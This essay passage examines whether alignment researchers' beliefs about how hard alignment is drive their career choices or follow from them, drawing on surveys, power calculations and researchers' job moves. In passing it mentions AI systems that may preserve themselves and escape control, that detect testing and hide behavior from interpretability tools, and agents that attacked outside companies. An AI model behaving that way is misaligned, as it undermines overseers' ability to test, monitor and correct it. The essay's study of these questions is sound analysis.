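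| Difference in average change | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40 points (the pure influence history) | 9 |
| 20 points (the half-and-half history) | 36 |
| 10 points | 142 |
| 6 points | 393 |

If the gap between labs and everyone else were really 40 points, a modest study could tell the three histories apart. But three weak filters would create a gap of only about 12 points. If jobs caused half of that gap, lab employees' beliefs would shift 6 points relative to everyone else's. A study would need 786 people to detect that shift, but only about 600 people work in technical AI safety.

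The labs are a tighter limit, because they had only 90 technical safety staff in the 2025 headcount, or perhaps twice that, and only people who join during the study count as movers. If 18 people join a year and half of them answer the surveys, the study gains 9 movers a year. A large group of stayers can partly make up for this. With 300 stayers, a panel would need about 19 movers to detect a 20-point difference, which would take a little over two years, and 93 to detect a 10-point difference, which would take more than ten years.

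The stronger designs are also slow. If a training program could randomly assign 40 fellows per round, 20 to each agenda, it would reach 36 per group after two rounds and 142 after eight. In practice it would need somewhat more, because fellows who share a mentor resemble each other. A study of a funding cut-off could take longer. If 20 applicants a year fall just below the line and 20 just above, and half of them respond, the study gains 10 people on each side per year. If grants from other funders dilute a 20-point effect to 12 points, detecting it takes 99 people on each side, or ten years of applications.

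Improving the questions would save more time than adding participants. If asking several questions about difficulty, each more than once, cut the standard deviation from 30 points to 15, every number in the table would fall to about a quarter of its value, and a study with 36 people in each group could detect a 10-point difference. With the original standard deviation, a study of that size would miss a 10-point difference about seven times in ten, so a finding of no effect would be weak evidence for either the labs or their critics.

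## What do surveys of alignment researchers show?

No one seems to have tracked alignment researchers' beliefs over time in a way that would show whether they choose work that fits their beliefs or adopt beliefs that fit their work. The existing surveys each covered part of the field at a single point in time. They were usually about the risk from AI or the most promising research, and rarely about how hard alignment is. None recorded what respondents believed before they took their jobs, but the results give some idea of how much beliefs differ between groups.

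### Differences between employers

The closest thing to a comparison of employers is more than five years old. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports on two questions that Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied (about 38%). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and second because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and individual answers ranged from 2% to 98%.

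The gap between a person's two answers is some evidence of how difficult they think alignment is, although neither question is about difficulty. For the first question, Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers who worked on safety for 200 years before advanced AI arrived. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but solvable should expect this to remove most of the danger, and so give two similar answers. Someone who thinks no amount of research would be enough should give a low first answer and a high second one. One person who answered 26% and 66% mentioned that alignment might be impossible, but also that developers might apply a solution badly and that safe systems might always lose out to more capable ones. The gap therefore reflects both beliefs about difficulty and pessimism about people and companies, much as p(doom) does.

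Only 27 of the 44 respondents named their employer. Five worked at MIRI and the others at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy or academic centers in Oxford and Berkeley. Nobody named DeepMind. Bensinger published the individual answers but chose not to analyze them, so he gave no averages by employer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Existential risk from AI survey results* had predicted that MIRI's estimates would be much higher than other people's, and reported that the prediction was correct.

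Bensinger's totals somewhat limit how much the MIRI staff could have affected the results. Among 19 technical and strategy researchers at MIRI, OpenAI and the academic centers, 11 answered more than 10% to the first question. At most five of those 11 were MIRI staff, so at least six of the other 14 researchers also answered more than 10%. The mean answer to the second question was about 40%. Even if the MIRI staff had averaged 80%, the other 39 people would have averaged about 35%.

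Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at these organizations and DeepMind would answer more than 10% to a question like his first one. The actual figure was 58%. He attributed this partly to changes in the field since 2017, but admitted that it cast doubt on his original claim. His report is more credible because it was awkward for a MIRI employee to say that he had overestimated how many people shared his concern.

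Technical researchers also seemed more likely than those who did only strategy to think that a lack of technical research was dangerous. Ten of the 15 technical researchers answered more than 10% to the first question, compared with one of the four in the strategy-only group. The technical researchers may have chosen their work because they held this view, or come to hold it because of their work. With only four people in the strategy-only group, the difference may also be chance.

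Since then ChatGPT has come out, and the frontier labs have hired many more safety researchers. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to break down by employer how difficult researchers think alignment is.

### Safety researchers and other AI researchers

A more recent survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), compares safety researchers with other people in AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies (about 10%). Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the other see future AI as an agent that will want to preserve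 itself and may escape control.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The first column seems to come from seven people, because every average in it is a multiple of one seventh before rounding. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for the study. The difference on the first two statements is still too large to be chance, but it's unsurprising, since few people who think the risks are overstated would go into AI safety.

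The gap between academics and industry is much smaller, and only about 14 people in industry answered. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry were more worried than academics. Most people in industry don't work at frontier labs, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether labs attract optimists.

Many participants didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew the idea at least fairly well, though Field's abstract gives the impression that this is the share who had heard of it. Similarly, 58% knew at most the name of scalable oversight.

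Of the people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggested that some skepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. It could equally be that people read more about safety because they are already worried.

### Which work researchers favor

Other surveys asked researchers what the field should work on. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). They recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, so there is no response rate. Much like the people McLean interviewed for FAR.AI, the researchers were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theory. They also generally doubted that current research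 was on track to solve alignment.

Researchers who doubt that the field is on track may think its agendas are wrong, or that the agendas need more people and time. For example, a researcher who thinks interpretability would take 20 years to succeed but expects AGI in 10 could doubt that the field is on track and still reasonably want more interpretability research.

Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers preferred evaluations and interpretability because these bring tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. This is Wentworth's streetlight argument, but they didn't ask respondents why they preferred one agenda to another. The explanation also suits AE Studio, which is interested in neglected approaches that the survey would mostly have classed as theory. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could check whether the people who most doubted the field's progress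 favored different agendas from everyone else.

One reader, who abandoned the survey partway through and found it long and badly worded, doubted that the sample represented alignment researchers. The reader guessed that the people who finished it were mostly junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their alignment work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These figures suggest that most respondents weren't hobbyists, but they don't show that busy senior researchers were as likely to take part as newcomers. Naming an employer was optional, so we don't know how many respondents worked at labs.

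The survey also found that researchers misjudged their colleagues' views. They thought most other alignment researchers saw safety and capabilities work as incompatible and expected AGI within five years, but most held neither view. So new employees at a lab could get the majority view wrong even if everyone shared their opinions.

The questions in the *Expert Survey* (2025) are closer to the importance and tractability that Hanna weighed. Fifty-three specialists rated 105 areas of AI safety and security research for both on five-point scales, and each area's score, out of 25, was the product of its two averages. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.7, apparently from nine raters, and evaluations of hacking ability scored 19.1, apparently from four.

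With four raters, one person's ratings can change the ranking. If one of the four had rated the tractability of hacking evaluations a point lower, the score would have fallen from 19.1 to 18.0. If the four work on such evaluations, a high score could reflect what they know about the area or their attachment to it. Comparing each person's ratings of their own area with other specialists' ratings of it would show how much they differ, but not whether knowledge or attachment explains the difference.

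*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports on questions that the organizers of a February 2026 summit put to leaders and prominent thinkers who were about to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. They may have thought technical work was nearly hopeless, or that it already had plenty of money compared with the other areas.

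Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of AI systems seizing power, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. We'd expect this if beliefs about timing drive priorities, but someone who already works on AI takeover may also find it easier to believe that AGI is close.

One commenter objected that the organizers had chosen guests partly for a shared set of views, which the commenter guessed covered only about 30% of thinking about the subject. The organizers acknowledged some selection but replied that attendees' views varied widely. Another commenter asked whether they had invited the strongest critics from several other camps, including MIRI, the campaign to pause AI, and Anthropic's circle. The survey doesn't break down responses by employer, so we can't tell how people from these camps answered.

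The survey question closest to Hanna's belief comes from CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, a report on polls that a small research group ran in 2026. The question was whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools. On the Effective Altruism Forum, 84% of voters agreed that they will, while a panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly split.

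This doesn't show that researchers are more hopeful about interpretability than forum readers. The panel's average was 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so it could easily have fallen on either side of zero. A reader counted about five panelists who mainly studied animal or AI welfare. Others found the wording too vague, and one said in the comments on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* that their answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions.

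### Asking people whether they changed their minds

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed 135 prominent safety and governance researchers for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and got 75 replies (56%). The organizations they listed include MIRI and Open Philanthropy but no frontier lab. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% between five scenarios and "other". Someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost certain and someone who thinks it very unlikely could give identical answers, so we can learn little from the survey about how difficult respondents think alignment is.

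Clarke and colleagues also asked how respondents' views had changed since their first year in the field. They found that 69% now gave less probability to the scenario they had named after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which involves a very rapid jump in capabilities. They pointed out that respondents may only have come to think that other disasters were likely to happen first. The figure also relies on respondents' memories of their earlier views and leaves out anyone who had quit the field. If people who still expected a sudden jump were more likely to quit, those who stayed would report more change than the average newcomer went through.

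Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, came closer to measuring the same researchers' beliefs twice. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to leading conferences. Most invitations went unanswered, which Gates thought had biased the sample towards friendlier people. In each 40- to 60-minute interview, Gates presented arguments that advanced AI might not do what its designers intended and might resist being shut down. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

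In the follow-up, Gates asked people whether they thought their beliefs had changed, instead of repeating the original questions. They could answer only yes or no, so we don't know how far their beliefs moved or in which direction. Some may have said yes to be polite, because Gates had also made the arguments to them. Only about three of the interviewees already worked on alignment, so the interviews are better evidence of how a conversation affects AI researchers in general than of how a job affects an alignment researcher.

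Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and had them rate the same statements before and after. Their ratings hardly changed, with no clear differences between the texts. But only 87 people completed the second ratings, about 22 for each text. With so few, he could have reliably detected only differences of about half a point or more on the five-point scale, even if changes in ratings were only half as spread out as the ratings themselves.

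An hour's conversation may well change people more than a few minutes' reading. But part of the contrast may come from the method, because people can feel that an argument affected them and still give the same rating as before. Clarke and colleagues' 69% has the same weakness.

Among Gates's interviewees, 55 discussed whether they would work on alignment, and 13 of those were potentially interested. The others mostly said that they had different priorities, interests or skills, or that they would need to see examples of the danger in current systems. Even the interested ones usually wanted to learn more or to have a specific question to work on, ideally one close to their existing research. So accepting the argument didn't seem to be enough to change an agenda, at least among people with established careers. None of the people who later reported doing something new at work had said in the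 interview that they were interested in alignment research, so stated interest was a poor predictor of later changes in work.

### Small groups and missing answers

The surveys show that beliefs differ between some groups, most clearly between safety researchers and other AI researchers. People within one group can also disagree widely. Estimates at the 2026 summit had a standard deviation of 24 points. Bensinger heard from five people at MIRI, and with that much spread, an average of five estimates is uncertain by about 30 points either way. Only a very large gap between MIRI and everyone else would show up clearly.

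Non-response alone can create a gap. Suppose that at both a lab and a campaign group, half the staff put the risk at 20% and the other half at 60%, so both groups average 40%. If the more worried people at the lab are half as likely to answer as their colleagues, the lab will seem to average 33.3%. If the more worried people at the campaign group are twice as likely to answer, it will seem to average 46.7%. The survey would show a 13-point gap that doesn't exist, slightly larger than the real 12-point gap that three weak filters could produce.

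Optional questions about employers make this worse. In Bensinger's survey, 17 of 44 respondents left the employer question blank, and their views may have differed from those of colleagues who answered it.

A better survey is feasible. If 38% of the people in the 2025 headcount replied, as in Bensinger's survey, there would be 34 responses from the labs and 194 from elsewhere, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 13 points between the two groups. If only 10% replied, as in Field's survey, there would be 9 and 51 responses, and the gap would have to be about 25 points to be reliably detected.

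Even a perfect version of this survey would cover only one point in time, so it wouldn't explain the gap. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) complained that people cite surveys of long-term AI researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind without mentioning selection effects. The same caution applies to surveys of MIRI's staff.

Bensinger could still turn his survey into a panel by asking the same people again. He removed respondents' names before publishing their answers, so he must have had at least some of the names. Some respondents have probably joined frontier labs since 2021, and their original answers would show what they believed before they took those jobs, but there wouldn't be many of them. If eight had moved to labs and 30 hadn't, and individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of 30 points, the two groups' average changes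 would have to differ by about 33 points for the survey to detect the difference reliably.

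## What do career moves show?

Unlike the surveys, career moves have a date and often a financial cost. If a researcher wrote down how hard she thought alignment was before she changed jobs, we can compare that with what she writes afterwards. If the move cost her money, we also know that her reasons were worth at least that much to her. Only a few researchers have left a record like this, and most of them are well known.

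### What each kind of move can reveal

We learn little about Hanna's view of alignment from her joining a frontier lab. The pay is good, the largest models are there, and both optimists and pessimists can think a lab's safety team is the most useful place to work. Joining is more revealing if she had already published views that most of her new colleagues don't share. Then the lab can't have hired her just for agreeing with it, and her later writing should show whether her views move toward theirs.

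We learn even less when a researcher stays at a company than when she leaves. She may think her work helps, or she may be waiting until she has worked there long enough to own her shares. Staying is informative mainly after she has had a strong reason to leave, such as a colleague's public resignation.

A change of agenda within the same company is more useful evidence than a move between companies, because the researcher's salary, shares and employer stay the same and so can't explain it. If a researcher moves from interpretability to AI control soon after writing that models will learn to hide things from interpretability tools, her belief probably drove the change. But we would need to know that the move was her idea. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to more practical problems, some members may have just gone along with the decision.

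A researcher who leaves for a rival lab usually keeps similar pay and similar work, so the move is mostly evidence of what she thinks of the two labs. If she keeps the same agenda, she has probably not changed her mind about what alignment requires.

Leaving at a financial loss is the strongest sign that a belief drives a choice, because motivated reasoning should push a person with valuable shares toward deciding that staying is fine. But the loss doesn't show which belief was responsible. Hanna might think that alignment is extremely hard, that her managers are dishonest, or that the whole industry is moving too fast. The size of the sacrifice also depends on her savings, because losing $500,000 matters much less to someone who already has $10 million.

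People who leave at a financial loss are also a selected group. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 alignment researchers conclude they should leave, but only one in ten of them is willing to give up their shares. Three leave, and 27 who agree with them stay. An outsider who assumed the other 97 were content would be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Carlsmith's move is the best documented, because he had spent years publishing his views on AI risk. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time in early 2019 and came to lead a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities. While there, he published his six-step estimate of the risk and raised it from about 5% to 10%. On November 3, 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would start at Anthropic in mid-November. His job would be to help design the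 document that sets out the character and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have.

He included a fairly full statement of his beliefs at the time. He thought the technology that companies like Anthropic are building had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building a superintelligence safely. Spending much of the past year working out the most promising plan he could had made him more pessimistic. In his summary, people would either get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem for them. Those systems would be doing research that people struggled to check, under commercial and geopolitical pressure, in a field where nobody can learn by trial and error from the worst failures.

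He thought he was "substantially more worried about classic existential risk from misalignment" than the median leader or staff member at Anthropic. He was estimating that median from outside, and AE Studio's survey found that researchers often misjudge their colleagues' views. If he had underestimated how worried Anthropic's staff were, the gap could seem to close after he joined even if no one had changed their mind.

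Carlsmith joined because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help and wanted to find out by trying it, not because he was optimistic. His view of the problem even counted somewhat against the job, because he gave some weight to the argument that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such a document, not from systems that obey a badly written one. If that argument is right, improving the document wouldn't do much about the hardest part of alignment.

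Carlsmith gave several reasons for trying anyway. Some risk comes from models that follow their instructions, and he expected the document's content to affect how well developers could get models to obey it. The document also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power, and might matter in ways he couldn't foresee. He also thought that he was especially well placed to do the work, which he described as partly philosophical; he has a doctorate in philosophy. His belief that alignment is hard probably explains why he works on AI risk at all, but his skills better explain his choice of job, much as Ines's and Marek's skills explained theirs.

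Carlsmith also considered whether someone with his worries should work at Anthropic. He thought the company was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he'd like to be. He didn't think this question settled whether to join, because his own work might do good even at a company that did harm. He said he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, because its attitudes to safety were closer to his own. He was therefore sorting between labs, even though he disagreed with the one he chose.

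He then listed ways the job might distort what he thought and said. Salary and equity could influence him, a company can be an echo chamber, and he described people as easily influenced by those around them. He might also speak less freely, and outsiders might take his presence as an endorsement.

His precautions varied in strength. He had negotiated in advance that Anthropic would have to approve only what he wrote about his work there. If he couldn't write as much as he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see the shares lose their value. To protect his beliefs, he planned to keep talking to people with varied views, and he was glad to have published his own first.

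However, he declined to promise that his views wouldn't move closer to those of his new colleagues, saying he had no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions. This is reasonable, since such a promise would commit him to ignoring good evidence that supported the majority view at Anthropic. But if his views do move that way, he and his critics could disagree about whether he had learned something or given in. He could have made that dispute easier to settle by saying in advance how far a few specific results would change his mind.

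### What Carlsmith has written since

Carlsmith hasn't visibly become more optimistic since he joined. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he still wanted governments and companies to be able to slow AI development when safety requires it. He thought a private company that takes a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A neutral third party would have to certify it before the company could legally proceed. He noted that this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now. An employee who had absorbed his company's commercial interests would be unlikely to ask for these requirements.

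In another passage, he asked advocates of restraint to accept that its costs could come to outweigh its benefits even while a significant risk of misalignment remained. A suspicious reader might point to this passage, but his main worry was that international restraint could concentrate power, which he had mentioned in his post before joining. He also rejected, as he had before, the idea that people concerned about AI should work only on restraint.

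Carlsmith's view of the technical problem also looks stable. In forum comments he wrote while still at Open Philanthropy, he divided alignment research into two parts. One resembles ordinary science, and he thought AI systems should be able to take it over at about the same time as biology or physics, provided they aren't secretly working against people. The other resembles philosophy or futurism, where experiments and proofs can't settle much, so it is harder to tell whether an AI system has done it well. He thought it very possible that capabilities research would be easier to automate than alignment research. Shah, by contrast, thinks alignment research is mostly ordinary machine learning and expects it to speed up about as much as capabilities research.

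Two months into the job, Carlsmith returned to the claim that alignment is hard because philosophy is hard. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) sets out which versions of that claim he accepts. He rejects the version on which people must build AI systems they would trust to rule the universe. That requirement would make alignment much harder, so rejecting it is a step towards optimism. But he had already rejected it in his previous essay, dated November 12, 2025, around the time he started work.

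These comparisons are limited evidence. Carlsmith was near the end of a planned series of essays when he changed jobs, so the later ones may largely report views he already held. They also don't give a new probability. The essay on restraint uses extinction risks of 50%, 60% and 10%, but only as hypothetical inputs to an example about two countries racing to build a superintelligence. In November 2025 he said only that his estimate was in the double digits, which would still be true if it had fallen from 60% to 15%. New estimates for his six steps would allow a much better comparison.

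### Jan Leike changes labs

Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He said publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to products. He joined Anthropic later that month to continue much the same research, including scalable oversight and the use of AI systems to do alignment research.

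He took his agenda with him, so we have little reason to think a new belief about the difficulty of alignment drove the move. He complained that OpenAI wasn't making enough effort. Someone could make that complaint whether they thought alignment was moderately or extremely hard, though someone who thought it trivial would be unlikely to.

Leike was optimistic at OpenAI in 2022. In his first year at Anthropic he grew more worried as models misbehaved in tests, and in early 2025 he was nervous. He became more hopeful in his second year as Anthropic's audit results improved, and by January 2026 he was more optimistic than ever. This timing suggests that he didn't simply adopt his new colleagues' hopes, since he should then have become more hopeful soon after he arrived.

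The order fits learning better than influence from colleagues, but it doesn't rule out a slower kind of influence. By 2026 Leike had led his team long enough to want its methods to work. A comparison with Dalrymple, who works for a British government agency, helps a little. His estimate of the risk fell to 5–8%, and according to Transformer, he was optimistic partly because he thought current models were more aligned than he had anticipated. He had no shares in Anthropic and no team there, yet he drew a similar conclusion from similar evidence, so Leike's optimism needn't have come from his job.

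Leike's most recent dated statement on alignment's difficulty also predates the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. He signed the staff letter that followed, but his signature doesn't show how hard he thinks alignment is. A new statement from him would show whether the attacks worried him as the models of early 2025 did.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon leave at a cost

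Kokotajlo had worked on AI risk before he joined OpenAI in 2022, and he left in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He expected to lose his vested shares, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth, unless he signed an agreement not to criticize OpenAI. He refused to sign. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it wouldn't take shares from former employees, so he kept his.

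The loss he expected matters more here than the loss he suffered, because he decided before OpenAI changed its policy. Leaving cost him his salary and any future shares, while refusing to sign put his vested shares at risk. He made the second, larger sacrifice to be free to speak. That is very good evidence that he sincerely distrusted OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about how hard he thought alignment was. That summer he publicly put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, but that estimate reflects how he expected companies to behave as well as the technical problem.

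Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. The post had more than 115 million views the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before any shares vest. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation.

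He could have collected those shares by waiting two more months, and a person who had doubts but was in no hurry would probably have waited. Either Coxon thought he couldn't go on doing the work for that long, or he wanted to be able to say that he had given up the money. Being able to say so has been useful to him, because some critics say that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors them, and only someone who left without shares can reply that he gave up the money. The reply is imperfect, because Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

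It is harder to say which belief led Coxon to leave the industry altogether. He told Axios that models were getting harder to monitor and can now detect when people are testing them, which bears on how difficult alignment is. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually force it to. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake, and objected to private companies making such decisions alone. A researcher who expected alignment to take 20 years of careful work would have reason to resign from a race, but so would one who expected it to take five.

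Others have been quick to interpret Coxon's reasons for leaving. In a television interview that September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately, according to Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Soares is a critic of Anthropic, and the story supports his criticism. Coxon's own statements are a better guide to why he left.

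### The same alarm, different choices

Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public and stayed at Anthropic. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, said extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

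Hubinger had thought since at least 2025 that alignment might turn out to be as hard as the Apollo program, so his reply was consistent with his earlier view. His new figure doesn't show whether he had become more worried, because his 2024 estimate of 20–25% covered only one route to catastrophe and had no ten-year limit.

Another colleague, Benton, had already quit Anthropic's safety team. Two weeks after leaving, he wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that humanity might not survive sharing the world with AI systems smarter than any person. He thought competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He was about to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates how safe companies' AI systems are.

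Four people at one company expressed similar alarm within a few days of each other but made three different choices. Coxon left the industry, Benton went to check on the industry from outside, and Hubinger and Marks continued their alignment research inside. Their beliefs about the danger can't explain the difference. Their views on where one person can do the most good might explain it, as might their savings, seniority and how much they like the work. We also can't assume that those who stayed were insincere in their alarm, since Coxon, who gave something up to leave, said much the same thing.

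Marks also claimed that the more senior Anthropic's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. If true, this would suggest that long service there doesn't generally make people complacent, but senior staff may have joined when the company was smaller and attracted more worried people, or worried employees may be more likely to stay and rise. His claim compares people at one point in time, so it has the same weakness as the surveys.

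### The cases side by side

| Person | Belief before | Move | Cost | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Risk of about 5%, later 10%; "double-digit" on joining | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, 2025 | None; he stood to gain shares | Still wants the option to restrain AI; no new figure |
| Leike | Optimistic in 2022 | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024, with the same agenda | Unclear | Nervous in early 2025, more optimistic than ever in January 2026 |
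| Kokotajlo | Worried about AI risk | Left OpenAI, 2024 | Expected to lose most of his family's wealth, but kept it | 70% chance of catastrophe |
| Coxon | Unclear | Left Anthropic and the industry, 2026 | Shares that would have begun to vest in two months | No other human activity is as dangerous |
| Benton | Unclear | Anthropic to METR, 2026 | Unclear | Humanity may not survive |
| Hubinger | Alignment may be as hard as the Apollo program | Stayed at Anthropic | None | More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |

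Leike is the clearest case of someone who joined a lab and grew more pessimistic, though only for a year or so. Coxon may be another. He presumably thought Anthropic was worth working for when he joined in the spring of 2026, but by September he no longer did. He came from OpenAI, though, so he may have been just as worried when he arrived but hoped a more cautious company would be different.

Leike grew more optimistic after he left OpenAI, but he had gone to another lab. None of the three who left the frontier labs altogether is known to have grown more optimistic since. Garriga-Alonso comes closest, but he became optimistic first and quit his safety job as a result. His move is as good an example of belief driving choice as Coxon's, though in the opposite direction.

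### Why these cases can't give a rate

Carlsmith joined Anthropic although he thought he was more worried than most of its staff, so labs don't hire only optimists. The cases of Coxon and Kokotajlo show that money doesn't always outweigh beliefs. But nobody counts the researchers who changed their minds and did nothing about it, so we can't say how often beliefs drive careers.

There is also no good count of departures. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023. That total treats the letter with more than 1,100 signatures as one event and Coxon's resignation as another, so we can't use it to calculate a departure rate. An earlier Fortune article (2026) noted that most of the public criticism had been aimed at OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely avoided it. Perhaps OpenAI gave its staff more reason to leave, or perhaps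 Anthropic's staff were more reluctant to criticize a company whose goals they shared.

Researchers who leave because they are worried are also more likely to get publicity, since those who leave because things are going well have no warning to give and few journalists would contact them. Suppose 20 alignment researchers leave the labs in a year. Eight leave because they have become more worried, six because they now think the problem is nearly solved and want to do something else, and six for ordinary reasons such as a move abroad. If half of the worried ones and only one of the hopeful ones explain themselves in public, the press will report five belief-driven departures, four of them by pessimists. Readers will think that 80% of departures are caused by growing worry, when the true figure is 40%.

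The cases aren't independent either. Benton had planned to write about his decision at some point, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it that week. Hubinger and Marks also spoke up in reply to Coxon. Three of the six rows in the table therefore depend partly on a single post on X.

The cost of resigning is also hard to compare between cases. Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. They may have believed just as strongly as Coxon and had less to give up, or they may have waited until leaving cost them less. We can't tell which from when they resigned.

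We could learn very little from even a random sample of six researchers. If three of the six had changed jobs because of their beliefs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole field that had done so would run from about 12% to 88%. The actual six are famous, articulate and mostly alarmed, so the real uncertainty is wider.

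## How much should a belief count if it may be a rationalization?

Hanna came to believe in interpretability only after she joined an interpretability team, but that doesn't show she is wrong. Philosophers call judging whether a belief is true by where it came from the genetic fallacy. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of arguing against smoking bans because the Nazis had one. The overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful doesn't depend on the Nazis, so the history of the bans doesn't matter.

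### Unsupported beliefs and false ones

A bad reason for holding a belief isn't evidence that the belief is false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that a magic eight-ball, which answers yes-or-no questions at random, is still right half the time. A critic can infer that a belief is false from its origin only by showing that the process behind it usually produces false beliefs, and such processes are rare. Suppose Hanna's salary gives her a motive to call alignment tractable whether it is or not. Someone who discovers this should stop counting her opinion as evidence, without taking it as evidence that alignment is hard. If he thought alignment was 50% likely to be tractable before he heard her opinion, he should return to about 50%.

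How a belief was formed can also count in its favor. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) opens with White's belief that a friend's baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and the memory both causes his belief and justifies it. When Hanna says she believes in interpretability because she has worked on it for three years, she may mean that she has seen the tools work. Or her belief may just come from three years of colleagues and salary, which would give nobody else a reason to agree with her.

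A belief's origin matters less when other evidence can settle whether the belief is true. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky used the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream no longer matters because experiments have confirmed the structure. Without such clear evidence, Yudkowsky thought, people need to consider where ideas come from, and to distrust anyone with suspect motives who can't offer arguments independent of their own authority. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, likewise argues that the psychological origins of belief in God would be irrelevant if we had incontrovertible evidence that God exists, but we don't. Nobody has conclusive evidence about how hard it will be to align a superintelligence either, so outsiders have to rely partly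 on experts and should care how the experts reached their opinions.

### What an opinion is worth to an outsider

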